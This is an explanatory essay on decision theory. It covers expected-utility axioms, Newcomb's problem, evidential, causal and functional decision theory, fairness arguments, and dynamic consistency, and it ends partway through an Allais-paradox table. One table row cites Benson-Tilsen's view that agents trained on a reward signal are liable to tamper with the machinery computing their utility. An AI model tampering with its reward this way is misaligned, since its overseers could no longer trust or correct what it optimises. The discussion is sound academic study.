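# What a decision theory should do besides maximise expected utility

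## What does expected utility maximisation say, and what does it leave open?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choice will lead to. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program, as long as it has options, beliefs about the world and preferences about outcomes. Most of the philosophers, economists, statisticians and computer scientists who work on the subject start from a single rule, which is to pick the option with the highest expected utility. The rule is compact and has strong mathematics behind it, but it is incomplete. An agent with only this rule could not yet act, and researchers have proposed many further properties that a sound way of choosing should have.

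The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces the rule to letters that Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat exchanged in 1654 about how to divide the stakes when a gambling game breaks off early. Pascal proposed paying each player the average of what that player might have won, with each sum weighted by its probability. Judging gambles by this average is poor general advice about money. Someone who needs their last dollar for food should not stake it on an even chance at two dollars, and most people would take a sure $100 over a coin flip between $50 and $150 without seeming foolish. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the satisfaction that money brings instead of the money itself, and suggested measuring it by the logarithm of a person's total wealth. On that formula, a gambler who owned nothing else would swap the coin flip for any sure sum above about $86.60.

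In modern terms, an outcome is a description of how things turn out in every respect the agent cares about. Its utility is a number for how good the agent takes it to be, and its probability is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is. The expected utility of an option A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = P(O₁) × u(O₁) + P(O₂) × u(O₂) + …

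The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses an example to show how utilities can be derived from preferences. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We give Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1, then offer the traveller a lottery between trips to those two cities, adjusting the odds until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has utility 3/4, because 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam had utility 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have utility 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Only the relative distances between utilities are meaningful, so we can't infer from them that one holiday is twice as good as another, or that one traveller wants Cardiff more than another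 does.

### The four axioms

The holiday example takes for granted that the traveller rates lottery tickets by their expected utility. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern removed that assumption. They started from bare preferences between lotteries, with no utilities in sight, and asked what those preferences would have to be like. Four conditions turn out to be enough:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds one at least as good as the other. (If each is at least as good as the other, the agent is indifferent.)
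- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The traveller's ticket was such a mixture.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a gamble between B and some third thing C is at least as good as a gamble between A and C at the same odds.

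Continuity rules out an outcome so terrible that no chance of it, however small, is worth a modest gain. Many people think that death is such an outcome, and that they would refuse any gamble that risked their life for $10. The encyclopedia notes that the same people will accept the small risk of death in crossing a road to pick up a dropped $10 bill. Independence means ignoring whatever two gambles have in common when comparing them. If the traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, then replacing Amsterdam with Bangkok as the consolation prize in a raffle for Cardiff cannot make the raffle worse.

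Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes, including lotteries that have other lotteries as prizes. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function exists such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

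This result is weaker than it may look, because the agent's preferences only have to fit the pattern. The agent need not calculate anything or have utilities in its head. Buchak points out that "maximise expected utility" can be an instruction to maximise the expectation of a given utility function, or just to have preferences that some utility function would fit. Only the second, looser instruction is equivalent to obeying the axioms. Philosophers still dispute whether a rational agent has to obey the axioms, especially independence.

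A more immediate limitation is that the theorem takes probabilities as given, and most choices don't come with them. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit has weather statistics at best, and must judge whether they apply today. With the theorem alone, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "we do not yet really have a decision theory." In 1954, Leonard Savage showed that the probabilities can also come from the agent. He treated an act as assigning an outcome to each possible state of the world. Breaking a sixth egg into the bowl, for example, gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten. He proved that an agent whose preferences between such acts obey a longer list of axioms behaves as if it had both a utility function and a probability for every state.

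### The empty slot in the formula

Savage's tables work only when the state of the world does not depend on the act, and often it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if she is going to pass, and also wasted effort if she is going to fail, so she should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as settled. The formula needs the probability of each state *if* she studies, and separately the probability if she does not:

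EU(A) = the sum, over all states S, of P(S if A) × u(A and S)

The advice now depends on how we read the "if". One candidate is the conditional probability P(S | A), defined as P(S and A) divided by P(A) whenever P(A) is above zero. This gives the student the right advice. But conditional probability measures how likely S is given A as evidence, which can differ from how much A influences S. For example, when a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is a reason to expect heads on the next toss, but it doesn't cause the next toss to land heads.

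The readings lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Earlier, a predictor who is right 99% of the time forecast the agent's choice, put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was that the agent would take that box alone, and then left.

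| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write one expected-utility formula with the "if" left open, and then fill it in three ways. (Dollars stand in for utility throughout.)

Evidential decision theory (EDT) says that an act should be judged by what one would expect on learning that one had taken it, so it uses probabilities conditional on the act. On learning that it had taken one box, the agent would be 99% sure that the box was full, so taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. On learning that it had taken both, it would see only a 1% chance of finding the $1,000,000, so taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An EDT agent therefore takes one box.

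Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an act should be judged by what it would cause, with everything it cannot affect held fixed. The forecast has already been made, so the agent's probability that the box is full, p, must be the same whichever act the agent imagines. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so a CDT agent takes both. Philosophers have formalised this idea in several ways. Robert Stalnaker used the probability of the statement "if I were to do A, then S would obtain", while David Lewis averaged over complete hypotheses about what depends causally on the act. Yudkowsky and Soares use Judea Pearl's causal graphs, setting the act directly and recalculating only what it affects. All these versions agree in Newcomb's problem.

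Functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, is the view that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but someone who imagines one returning a different answer to 6288 + 1048 should not imagine the other still returning 7336. A good predictor has, in effect, a working model of the agent's procedure, so an FDT agent that imagines taking both boxes also imagines that the predictor forecast this. It therefore calculates the same expected payoffs as the EDT agent, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, and takes one box.

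EDT and FDT reach the same figures by different reasoning, and they disagree in a second case, in which smoking does not cause cancer but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke. The lesion does not run or model anyone's decision procedure, so the chance of cancer stays the same when an FDT agent imagines choosing differently.

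When critics complain that two-boxers leave with less money, defenders of CDT usually reply that the predictor has set out to reward irrational people. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky and Soares measure the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent, whereas on the standard view a rational choice can leave the agent poorer than an irrational one. Unlike CDT, FDT also needs a model of what would change if a piece of mathematics came out differently. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody knows how to derive such a model from observation and experiment, and in Newcomb's problem they construct it by hand.

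### Three questions that the rule runs together

EDT, CDT and FDT agree on how much a million dollars is worth and on averaging utilities to evaluate an action. In 1999 James Joyce proved a representation theorem that covers both EDT and CDT because it leaves open how to read the "if" in "if I take this action". Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT fits the theorem too. The axioms therefore don't determine what to choose in Newcomb's problem. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) conclude in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, "Expected utility maximization alone is not sufficient to determine the best available action!"

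The job of a decision theory can usefully be split into three questions. How should an agent score a gamble, once it knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities? What else should it treat as different when it imagines taking an act? How should a choice made before learning something relate to a choice made afterwards? Expected utility answers the first question. An agent that ranked gambles by their worst possible outcome would answer it differently, and could still use evidential, causal or functional reasoning. A theory's answer to the second question is its supposition rule, and EDT, CDT and FDT have different ones.

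*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the question about time with a game. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal chance, looks at it, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by being honest, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks. If Alice sees a Low card and decides on the spot, she shows it, so p drops to 0 and she loses nothing. But if she decides this way, Bob can infer that a hidden card is High, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws High.

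A policy is a complete plan that gives an act for every observation the agent might make. Alice has four policies, since she can show or hide a High card and show or hide a Low card. Always hiding leaves Bob at p = 1/2 and costs her 25 cents every time. Each of the other three lets Bob infer the card and costs her 50 cents on average. Updateless choice means choosing the policy that looks best before any observation, then following it. An updateless Alice hides her Low card, even though showing it would save her 25 cents in that case.

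The idea goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm with access to its own source code and a single string of data containing all its memories and sensory inputs. Dai's updateless decision theory combines the choice of policies with a supposition rule much like FDT's. A theory can have the first part without the second. Soares and Fallenstein also describe an updateless version of CDT, which chooses whole policies but still supposes them causally. Demski and Garrabrant observe that updateless choice requires the earlier self to foresee every situation that might arise, whereas a real agent keeps thinking of possibilities it had never considered.

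### A standard is not yet a procedure

People often misunderstand one another because "decision theory" can mean two things. It can mean a standard that a choice must meet to count as good, or it can mean a decision procedure, which is a rule that takes a description of a situation and returns a choice, and is precise enough to be a program. Someone can accept a standard without wanting any agent to run the matching procedure. For instance, a causal decision theorist can hold that taking one box is irrational but that cultivating a disposition to take one box is rational, provided the disposition is in place before the predictor looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory offers this as a way to reconcile the two camps. By the same reasoning, a programmer who accepted causal decision theory as a standard might well write a program that takes one box.

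A standard may also be impossible to carry out. Soares and Fallenstein want a precise definition of the best available decision, though they grant that no machine could compute it. They think that people who cannot say what the best decision is, even in theory, are probably not ready to design shortcuts to it. Yudkowsky and Soares present their equations both as standards and as recipes that a machine could follow in principle, but admit that maximising over every possible act is intractable for a realistic model of the world. They expect simplified versions of EDT, CDT and FDT to keep the originals' relative strengths and weaknesses. This is plausible for Newcomb's problem, where the arithmetic takes one line, but they do not prove it.

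A program that simply applied the rule would soon run into problems. The sum may have no finite value, as with a lottery that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8 and so on, where every term adds 50 cents. The agent may also hold a false belief about an act it never takes. *Desiderata for decision theory*, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, describes an agent that is sure picking up a $10 bill would bring bees, so it leaves the bill alone and never learns otherwise. An agent could test its beliefs by trying things out, but some experiments do irreversible damage. It may also have to act before it has finished the calculation, and the formula has no term for the time and computation that thinking uses. Finally, a CDT agent that expects to meet Newcomb's predictor next week would calculate, by its own rule, that it should rewrite itself today into an agent that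 takes one box.

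## Which properties have been asked of a decision theory, and how should one be judged?

The example of the agent that leaves a $10 bill alone for fear of bees comes from Benson-Tilsen's list of 29 properties he would like a decision theory to have. He shared the list as a draft for other researchers to correct, and he begins it with the theory's purpose. In his view, a decision theory should direct a process of reasoning about consequences so that it works out how to achieve particular goals, and should direct autonomous agents so that they reliably achieve particular goals. The first purpose applies even to a program that only answers questions. Such a program is useful because it computes things relevant to its users' goals, so somebody must have directed it towards those goals. He accepts that AI designers may never need the theory, since they might leave its more philosophical questions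 to human judgement. He still thinks people should work on it, because the problem looks fundamental and could take a long time, with each step depending on the one before.

The properties fall into four groups: optimal reasoning, philosophically sound reasoning, optimal decision-making and philosophically sound decision-making. Optimal reasoning means answering as many questions as possible, as accurately and efficiently as possible. Optimal decision-making means getting highly valued outcomes in as many settings as possible. Benson-Tilsen would call either problem solved once someone proved which reasoner or agent is best, or that no best one can exist. "Philosophically sound" is a looser standard. A good theory of decisions should let people examine an agent's design and explain, persuasively and correctly, whether it acts for reasons they would endorse. An optimal agent could still fail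 this test if it did well for reasons that nobody understood.

Most of the properties come in several versions, which differ in the agent's resources (such as time, memory, randomness or the strength of the logic it uses for proofs), the rivals or benchmark it has to match, whether it has to do well in practice or only in the limit of endless experience, and the kind of environment it faces. The version matters a great deal because a learning agent might be certain to match the best possible policy eventually, in a game where no mistake is permanent, and still do worse than a simple rule of thumb for the first million rounds.

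The table gives the main entries, with Benson-Tilsen's opinion of each when he wrote.

| Group | What the reasoner or agent should do | His view at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | Have beliefs that refer to real things in the world | Existing AI frameworks go some way towards this |
| | Answer sensibly when people ask "what if we did this?" | A thorny problem that seems quite important |
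| Optimal decisions | Do as well as any rival wherever success depends only on the agent's actions | Known algorithms manage it in standard learning environments, and some proof-based agents to an extent |
| | Do the same when time and memory have a cost | Mostly open, but looks tractable |
| | Avoid false beliefs about an untaken act that stop it from ever taking the act | Agents that explore generally manage; simpler expected-utility maximisers often fail |
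| | Never risk catastrophe just to gather information | Seems in direct conflict with exploring to correct false beliefs |
| | Choose which calculations to run by their value for the decision | Essentially open |
| | Act as though it controls whatever runs or predicts its reasoning | A key open problem; existing theories leave too much unspecified |
| | Take account of being part of the world it reasons about | No general theory |
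| Sound decisions | Have no incentive to replace its own way of choosing | Not too hard technically; the interesting task is to find a natural procedure with this property |
| | Have accurate beliefs about what each of its possible acts would bring | Hard to formalise, and other problems might reduce to it |
| | Leave alone the machinery that computes its utility | Agents with goals in the outside world probably would; agents trained on a reward signal are liable to tamper |

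Some of these properties overlap. Benson-Tilsen suggests that coordinating with copies of oneself, cooperating with other agents and resisting blackmail are all special cases of acting as though one controls whatever runs or predicts one's reasoning.

Benson-Tilsen also asks for good counterfactuals, meaning beliefs about what would happen if someone took a given act. Two entries on his list ask for them, the first for answering people's questions about their own plans and the second for an agent's beliefs about its own options. A reader who agreed with most of the list replied under his post that the first might be neither important nor soluble, and asked why he thought otherwise. His own remarks about the second lend some support to this doubt. He says that it is hard to formalise, hard to make progress on and hard to know when you have finished. We can check a belief about what an act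 would lead to if someone takes the act. If nobody does, we never get that evidence, so it isn't obvious what would make the belief correct. Giving up on the goal would still be a serious loss if other problems on the list do reduce to it. An alternative is to rate an agent's counterfactuals by how well the agent does when it relies on them, instead of by whether they are correct, but that requires a measure of doing well.

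The same reader disputed Benson-Tilsen's view that it doesn't matter much whether an agent copes with bizarre environments, such as ones that contain time travel or infinite computing power. Such worlds, the reader answered, might be so much bigger or richer than ordinary ones that their value would outweigh everything else. An agent that wrongly believed this would also make mistakes.

### What a list can achieve

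A list of desired properties can be useful even without a theory, as *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) showed in the narrower field of logical uncertainty. This is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not yet worked out, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Nobody could say what would count as a satisfactory account of good reasoning under logical uncertainty, so researchers had been listing features that intuition demands and looking for patterns and incompatibilities among them.

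The paper lists 17 such features, drawn from several decades of work. The first is that a computer can carry out the method. The second is that the beliefs it approaches, given unlimited time, should be logically consistent. The fourth is that, without better evidence, the reasoner should go by how often similar claims are true, for example by giving about a 10% chance that some distant digit of π is a 7. The twelfth is that nobody should be able, in practice, to sell the reasoner a set of bets that loses money whatever happens (a Dutch book).

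Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to satisfy only numbers 1 and 12. Their version of number 12 requires that no efficiently computable betting strategy can win unlimited sums from the reasoner while risking only a limited amount. They then proved that this requirement implies numbers 2 to 11, which people had wanted for separate reasons. This is some evidence that the requirement captures part of what good reasoning is.

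Garrabrant and colleagues kept computability and consistency but gave up number 13, which Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964. It says that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a general claim, eventually all of them, should approach certainty that the claim is true. No method can satisfy numbers 1, 2 and 13 together, though 13 sounds at least as reasonable as the others. Sawin and Demski also showed in 2013 that a computable method cannot satisfy even a very weak form of consistency if it satisfies number 13 and never assigns certainty to an unproved statement.

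Satisfying an item can also mean less than it seems, because the algorithm has some of its properties only in the limit, or with errors that shrink very slowly. It fails number 14, which requires an efficient method that people could use in practice, and number 15, which requires the reasoner to concentrate on questions that matter for a decision. It is unclear how well it does on number 16, which requires sensible answers to questions about impossible situations. An agent faces such a question whenever it considers what would follow if its own fixed program returned a different answer.

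Decision theorists have not agreed on a single requirement, like number 12, from which the rest of their list would follow. The nearest candidate is success, the requirement that people who use a decision procedure get the most of what they want.

### Why ain'cha rich?

No decision procedure can succeed everywhere, because for any algorithm there is a conceivable world where whoever runs it is fined $1,000, whatever they choose. Someone who makes all the same choices using a different algorithm would not be fined there. The fine is therefore bad luck and no evidence that people who run the first algorithm choose badly. Rewards can be unearned too. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. It does poorly in most situations, but a reliable predictor could enrich everyone who follows it and punish everyone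 else.

People who want to judge decision theories by results therefore compare them only on fair problems. A problem is fair if the payoff depends only on what the agent does or would do, and not on how it reaches its choice. Under the heading of optimal decisions, Benson-Tilsen first asks that a theory do as well as any rival on fair problems.

The best-known argument from results concerns Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. If a two-boxer claims to be the rational one, a one-boxer can reply, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed this challenge in the 1970s. Causal theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. They base this on a comparison with the smoking case, where giving up cigarettes would not remove the lesion. Likewise, leaving the $1,000 behind would not have filled an empty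 box. Causal theorists also object that every one-boxer could have done better by taking both boxes. A friend who could see into the opaque box would hope that you take both, whether or not it was empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that "this problem rewards irrationality" can explain why a theory with other known faults sometimes does well. Alphabetical decision theory gives bad advice in nearly every other problem, and they think EDT gives bad advice about smoking. But an FDT agent takes one box and also smokes, so calling its one-boxing irrational assumes what is in dispute. They also deny that the predictor is like the lesion. Suppose a CDT agent could sign a binding agreement to take one box, before the predictor makes the forecast, and another not to smoke. It would sign the first, which greatly raises its chance of a million dollars, and turn down the second, which does nothing for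 its health. So even a CDT agent would treat the two problems differently. Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares consider Newcomb's problem fair because anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever their reasons.

Schwarz replies that the meaning of "depends" matters here. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the payoff depends both on the agent's act and on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent doesn't control. If "depends" means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better in the long run across many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

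Under a more neutral test, a problem is fair if any two agents who would make the same choices in the same circumstances can expect the same payoffs. Applying this test doesn't require deciding what else to treat as different when imagining an act. A problem in which agents are fined for using a particular algorithm fails the test. Newcomb's problem passes if the predictor's forecasts depend only on how people would choose. A causal theorist could accept the test and agree that one-boxers win, but still deny that winning in this sense makes an act rational.

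### What counts as doing well?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill found that the phrases Yudkowsky and Soares use for success do not all mean the same thing. They variously refer to the utility that agents following functional decision theory get, the average payoff if an agent faced the same dilemma repeatedly, the utility a theory tends to achieve in practice, and performance across fair problems. In one passage, Yudkowsky and Soares even defend an act that leaves the agent poorly off in the world it actually sees, because the same way of choosing does well in other possible worlds.

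MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares most often judge a decision theory by how much utility it would give an agent over its lifetime. He regards this as a test of decision procedures, whereas philosophers propose CDT and EDT as standards for judging acts, so he finds it odd to compare the two with FDT as rivals. Which theory passes the test also depends on the agent's circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any parent would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies that he would want her to follow anything else if she lived where people burned FDT's followers at the stake. And no human brain can carry out the calculations of EDT, CDT or FDT at every moment, so the best procedure for a person is probably a collection of rules of thumb. He would rather apply CDT separately to acts, characters and procedures, and accept that the right character will sometimes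 produce a wrong act.

MacAskill also describes a case in which he thinks FDT does badly by any measure of success. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases simulated you long ago, and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. She left a note saying she predicted you would take the right box. You are alone in the universe and will never meet another predictor. An FDT agent, he says, takes the left box and burns to death, which violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, that an agent who is certain what each act will bring should choose the act that brings the most.

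Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, answered in a comment under MacAskill's critique that success should mean expected utility calculated from the start of the problem, before the agent has observed anything. Going right costs $100 every time, while going left costs nothing except in one case out of 10²⁴, when it is fatal. On Demski's measure, going left is therefore the better policy for anyone who would not pay 10²⁶ dollars to stay alive. He adds that nobody should pose a decision problem without saying how agents come to be in it, and that a fair test of a theory looks at how its followers do across all the situations this process might produce.

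MacAskill had heard this proposal before he published, and offered a counterexample. Suppose you thought you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but you have since tried both and now prefer hummus. He says that avocado is still the better choice by your original beliefs, which is absurd. Demski replied that we should evaluate policies. From the original point of view, the best policy is to eat whichever sandwich you turn out to like, so you should have the hummus. The reply works for sandwiches because what you learn by tasting has no influence on what anyone put in front of you. It doesn't remove the disagreement about the bomb, where the policy that looked best at the start requires a different act from the one that looks best now.

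Schwarz traces the disagreement between CDT and FDT to which people are being compared. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1 to keep a ruinous secret. Among people who receive such a demand, those who follow CDT pay the dollar and are safe, while those who follow FDT refuse and lose everything. Among people in general, FDT's followers may do better, because blackmailers who can foresee a refusal seldom bother them. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should care about how it would do among people in general. He adds that the engineer could get much the same benefit by changing what a CDT agent wants, either by making it too proud to pay or by making it care about other people.

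He also describes a case in which he thinks people who follow FDT end up worse off over their whole lives. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended childlessness, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends that he have children. A son who followed CDT would stay childless and be happier.

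One of Schwarz's readers objected that situations in which CDT does better are less likely to arise than those in which FDT does. The reader added that a world that punishes people for following FDT can't count against the theory, since no theory can protect its followers from that kind of punishment. Schwarz conceded that selfish agents often do better on average with FDT, but he doesn't accept population averages as the test. He would instead compare results over a wide range of decision problems, however people got into them, though he admits he can't prove that this test is better. The two sides therefore agree on much of the arithmetic but disagree about whether a theory deserves credit for the bad situations its followers never face.

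### Imposing a theory on everyone

Sjölander (2026) complains in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that philosophers often say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He scores a decision theory d by E(U(d)), the average utility people would have if a policy-maker got a whole population to follow d, perhaps through education or regulation.

Sjölander represents a population by a set of equations in which each person's background factors and choices determine what happens to them. An EDT agent picks the act with the highest average utility among people who take it. His CDT agent picks the act that would give the highest average utility if everyone took it. He proposes a third theory, personal decision theory, whose followers each pick the act they expect to be best for themselves in particular.

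He then proves that personal decision theory scores at least as high as any other, assuming that agents are right about the quantity they maximise under their theory, and that the theory affects their utility only through the acts they choose. On the same assumptions, CDT scores at least as high as EDT. Suppose that smoking suits 60% of people and harms the other 40%, and that people get a utility of 1 if they make the choice that suits them and 0 otherwise. If everyone followed Sjölander's version of CDT, everyone would smoke and average utility would be 0.6. If everyone followed personal decision theory, each person would make the choice that suits them and the average would be 1.

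The theorem is sound, but it depends mainly on its first assumption. For followers of personal decision theory, being right means knowing exactly what each act would bring them, and people who know that can hardly choose badly. Philosophers usually let a CDT agent use everything it knows about itself. With the same knowledge, such an agent would choose as followers of personal decision theory do, and Sjölander himself suspects that some authors understood CDT this way all along.

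His treatment of Newcomb's problem is more informative, because there the second assumption fails. A good predictor may detect which theory someone follows, perhaps from their eye movements or brain activity, and fill the box accordingly. The theory then affects its followers' wealth by a route that does not pass through their act. Under CDT and personal decision theory everyone takes both boxes, and under EDT everyone takes one, provided the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the chance that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. CDT scores higher than EDT if

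Δ < $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001

and EDT scores higher if Δ is larger than that. If the predictor goes only by people's age, sex and education, changing their decision theory will not change the forecasts. Δ is then zero, and CDT wins by $1,000 a head. If the predictor remains 99% accurate whatever theory people follow, Δ is 0.98 and EDT wins by $979,000. The description "a predictor who is right 99% of the time" fits both kinds of predictor, so it doesn't settle which theory a policy-maker should prefer.

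### Boxes filled by statistics

The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks that 57 years of argument about Newcomb's problem have failed to produce a consensus because people don't picture it concretely. With the usual sums of money, EDT and CDT disagree as soon as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, which ordinary statistics could achieve. Neal uses a series of cases to argue that one should take both boxes against such a predictor.

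Neal begins with the smoking lesion, where nearly everyone agrees that one should smoke. A dying smoker who is asked "if you're so smart, why are you dying?" can truthfully blame the lesion. Many defenders of EDT also say that one should smoke. They argue that anyone who notices a craving for cigarettes already has the bad news about the lesion, so smoking gives them no further bad news. Neal then changes the story so that everybody craves cigarettes equally, and the lesion works by making people more likely to use a decision rule such as CDT. The craving is no longer evidence of the lesion, and EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal thinks smoking is as sensible as before, because the causal structure is the same.

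He then describes what he calls an impersonal Newcomb problem. The predictor surveys the adults of Toronto and makes a single forecast for all of them. If it predicts that most would take one box, it puts a million dollars in every opaque box. Otherwise it leaves them all empty. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, but not which. If you consider yourself a typical Torontonian and find yourself taking one box, you should be 80% confident that most people do the same and that your box is full. EDT therefore recommends taking one box. But all the opaque boxes have the same contents, so two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the usual argument against two-boxing, that one-boxers end up richer, doesn't apply.

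Sjölander's policy-maker, who could choose a rule for all of Toronto before the survey, would handle this case differently. They would choose one-boxing, and everyone would get $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. An individual who chooses after the survey gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. Both calculations are correct, but the first compares rules for the whole city, while the second compares one person's options once the survey is over.

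In the final case the predictor sorts people into groups by ordinary facts, such as where they were born, how tall they are and whether they have taken a philosophy course, and knows what share of each group takes one box. (To find this out, the predictor would first have to trick a sample of people into believing that it could already predict them.) In one of Neal's examples there are two groups. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger group, which makes it 77% accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. His figures imply the following average winnings:

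| | Share of people | Share who take one box | Chance that the opaque box is full | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 80% | 5% | 13.9% | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Smaller group | 20% | 55% | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | 100% | 15% | 31% | about $770,000 | about $231,000 |

On average, the one-boxers leave with more than three times as much as the two-boxers, but within each group the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more. One-boxers are richer overall only because more of them belong to the group that the predictor favours, and nobody changes groups by giving up the $1,000. So "why ain'cha rich?" is a weak argument here. The problem also fails the neutral test of fairness, since two people who would make the same choices can expect very different sums if they belong to different groups.

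The argument works only if the participants know rather little. A philosophy student who knew that the predictor had asked only about her field of study, and that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, could work out that her box was empty. EDT would then also recommend taking both boxes. Neal shows that people with no information that distinguishes one group from another should still trust the predictor's stated accuracy, whichever choice they make.

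The philosopher Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, had already rejected a similar argument in 2014. According to that argument, taking both boxes would be right whatever the hidden causes turned out to be, so it must be right for someone who doesn't know them. Ahmed replied that a person's choice is evidence about the box only until they learn the causes, so the two situations need separate answers. Neal responds with the version of the smoking case in which the lesion affects people's decision rules. In that case, EDT seems to recommend paying to find out whether one has the lesion, and then smoking whatever the result. Neal finds this clearly irrational, though a committed follower of EDT could accept it.

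Neal gives the opposite advice about a predictor who is almost never wrong. He thinks the predictor would need to simulate the participant's thoughts in detail to be that accurate. If simulated thinking is conscious, as many philosophers of mind believe, a participant can't tell whether they are the original or the simulation. Choosing one box inside the simulation causes the predictor to fill it, so a CDT agent who might be the simulation has a causal reason to take one box.

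FDT may give the same advice in both cases. MacAskill objects that a predictor could rely on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English both, without running or modelling anyone's decision procedure, and that an FDT agent would then have to take both boxes. He finds this embarrassing for FDT because much of its appeal comes from one-boxing. Neal's cases make taking both boxes look more like the right answer.

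## Must earlier plans and later choices agree?

Alice's best plan in the card game is to hide every card, but once she has drawn a Low card she would rather show it. She lacks dynamic consistency, which is agreement between the plan an agent makes in advance and what it prefers when the time comes. So does the agent in MacAskill's bomb case. Both are inconsistent because someone else, Bob or the predictor, responds to the agent's whole policy.

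Ordinary decision trees contain nobody like that. A tree forks wherever the agent makes a choice or chance settles something, and the chances don't depend on what the agent plans to do further along. In such trees an agent is dynamically consistent if it maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule (on learning E, it replaces the probability of each state S with P(S | E)). Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, shows why in one line of algebra. The expected utility of a plan is an average of averages:

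EU(plan) = the sum, over everything E the agent might learn, of P(E) × EU(rest of the plan, given E)

Suppose the agent learns E and finds a better way to continue than the one it planned. Including that continuation in the original plan would have raised the plan's expected utility, so the original plan was not the best available.

This also makes the trees easy to solve by computer. Dynamic programming starts from the last choices, finds the best act at each, treats its value as an outcome, and works back to the start. If a tree has 20 either/or choices on 20 separate branches, this method needs 20 comparisons, whereas comparing complete plans would mean scoring 1,048,576 of them.

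### A plan that the agent overturns

In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices where many people don't maximise expected utility. In the table, $0 has utility 0, $1 million has utility 1 and $5 million has utility 2.

| Lottery | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | 1 | 1 |
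| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

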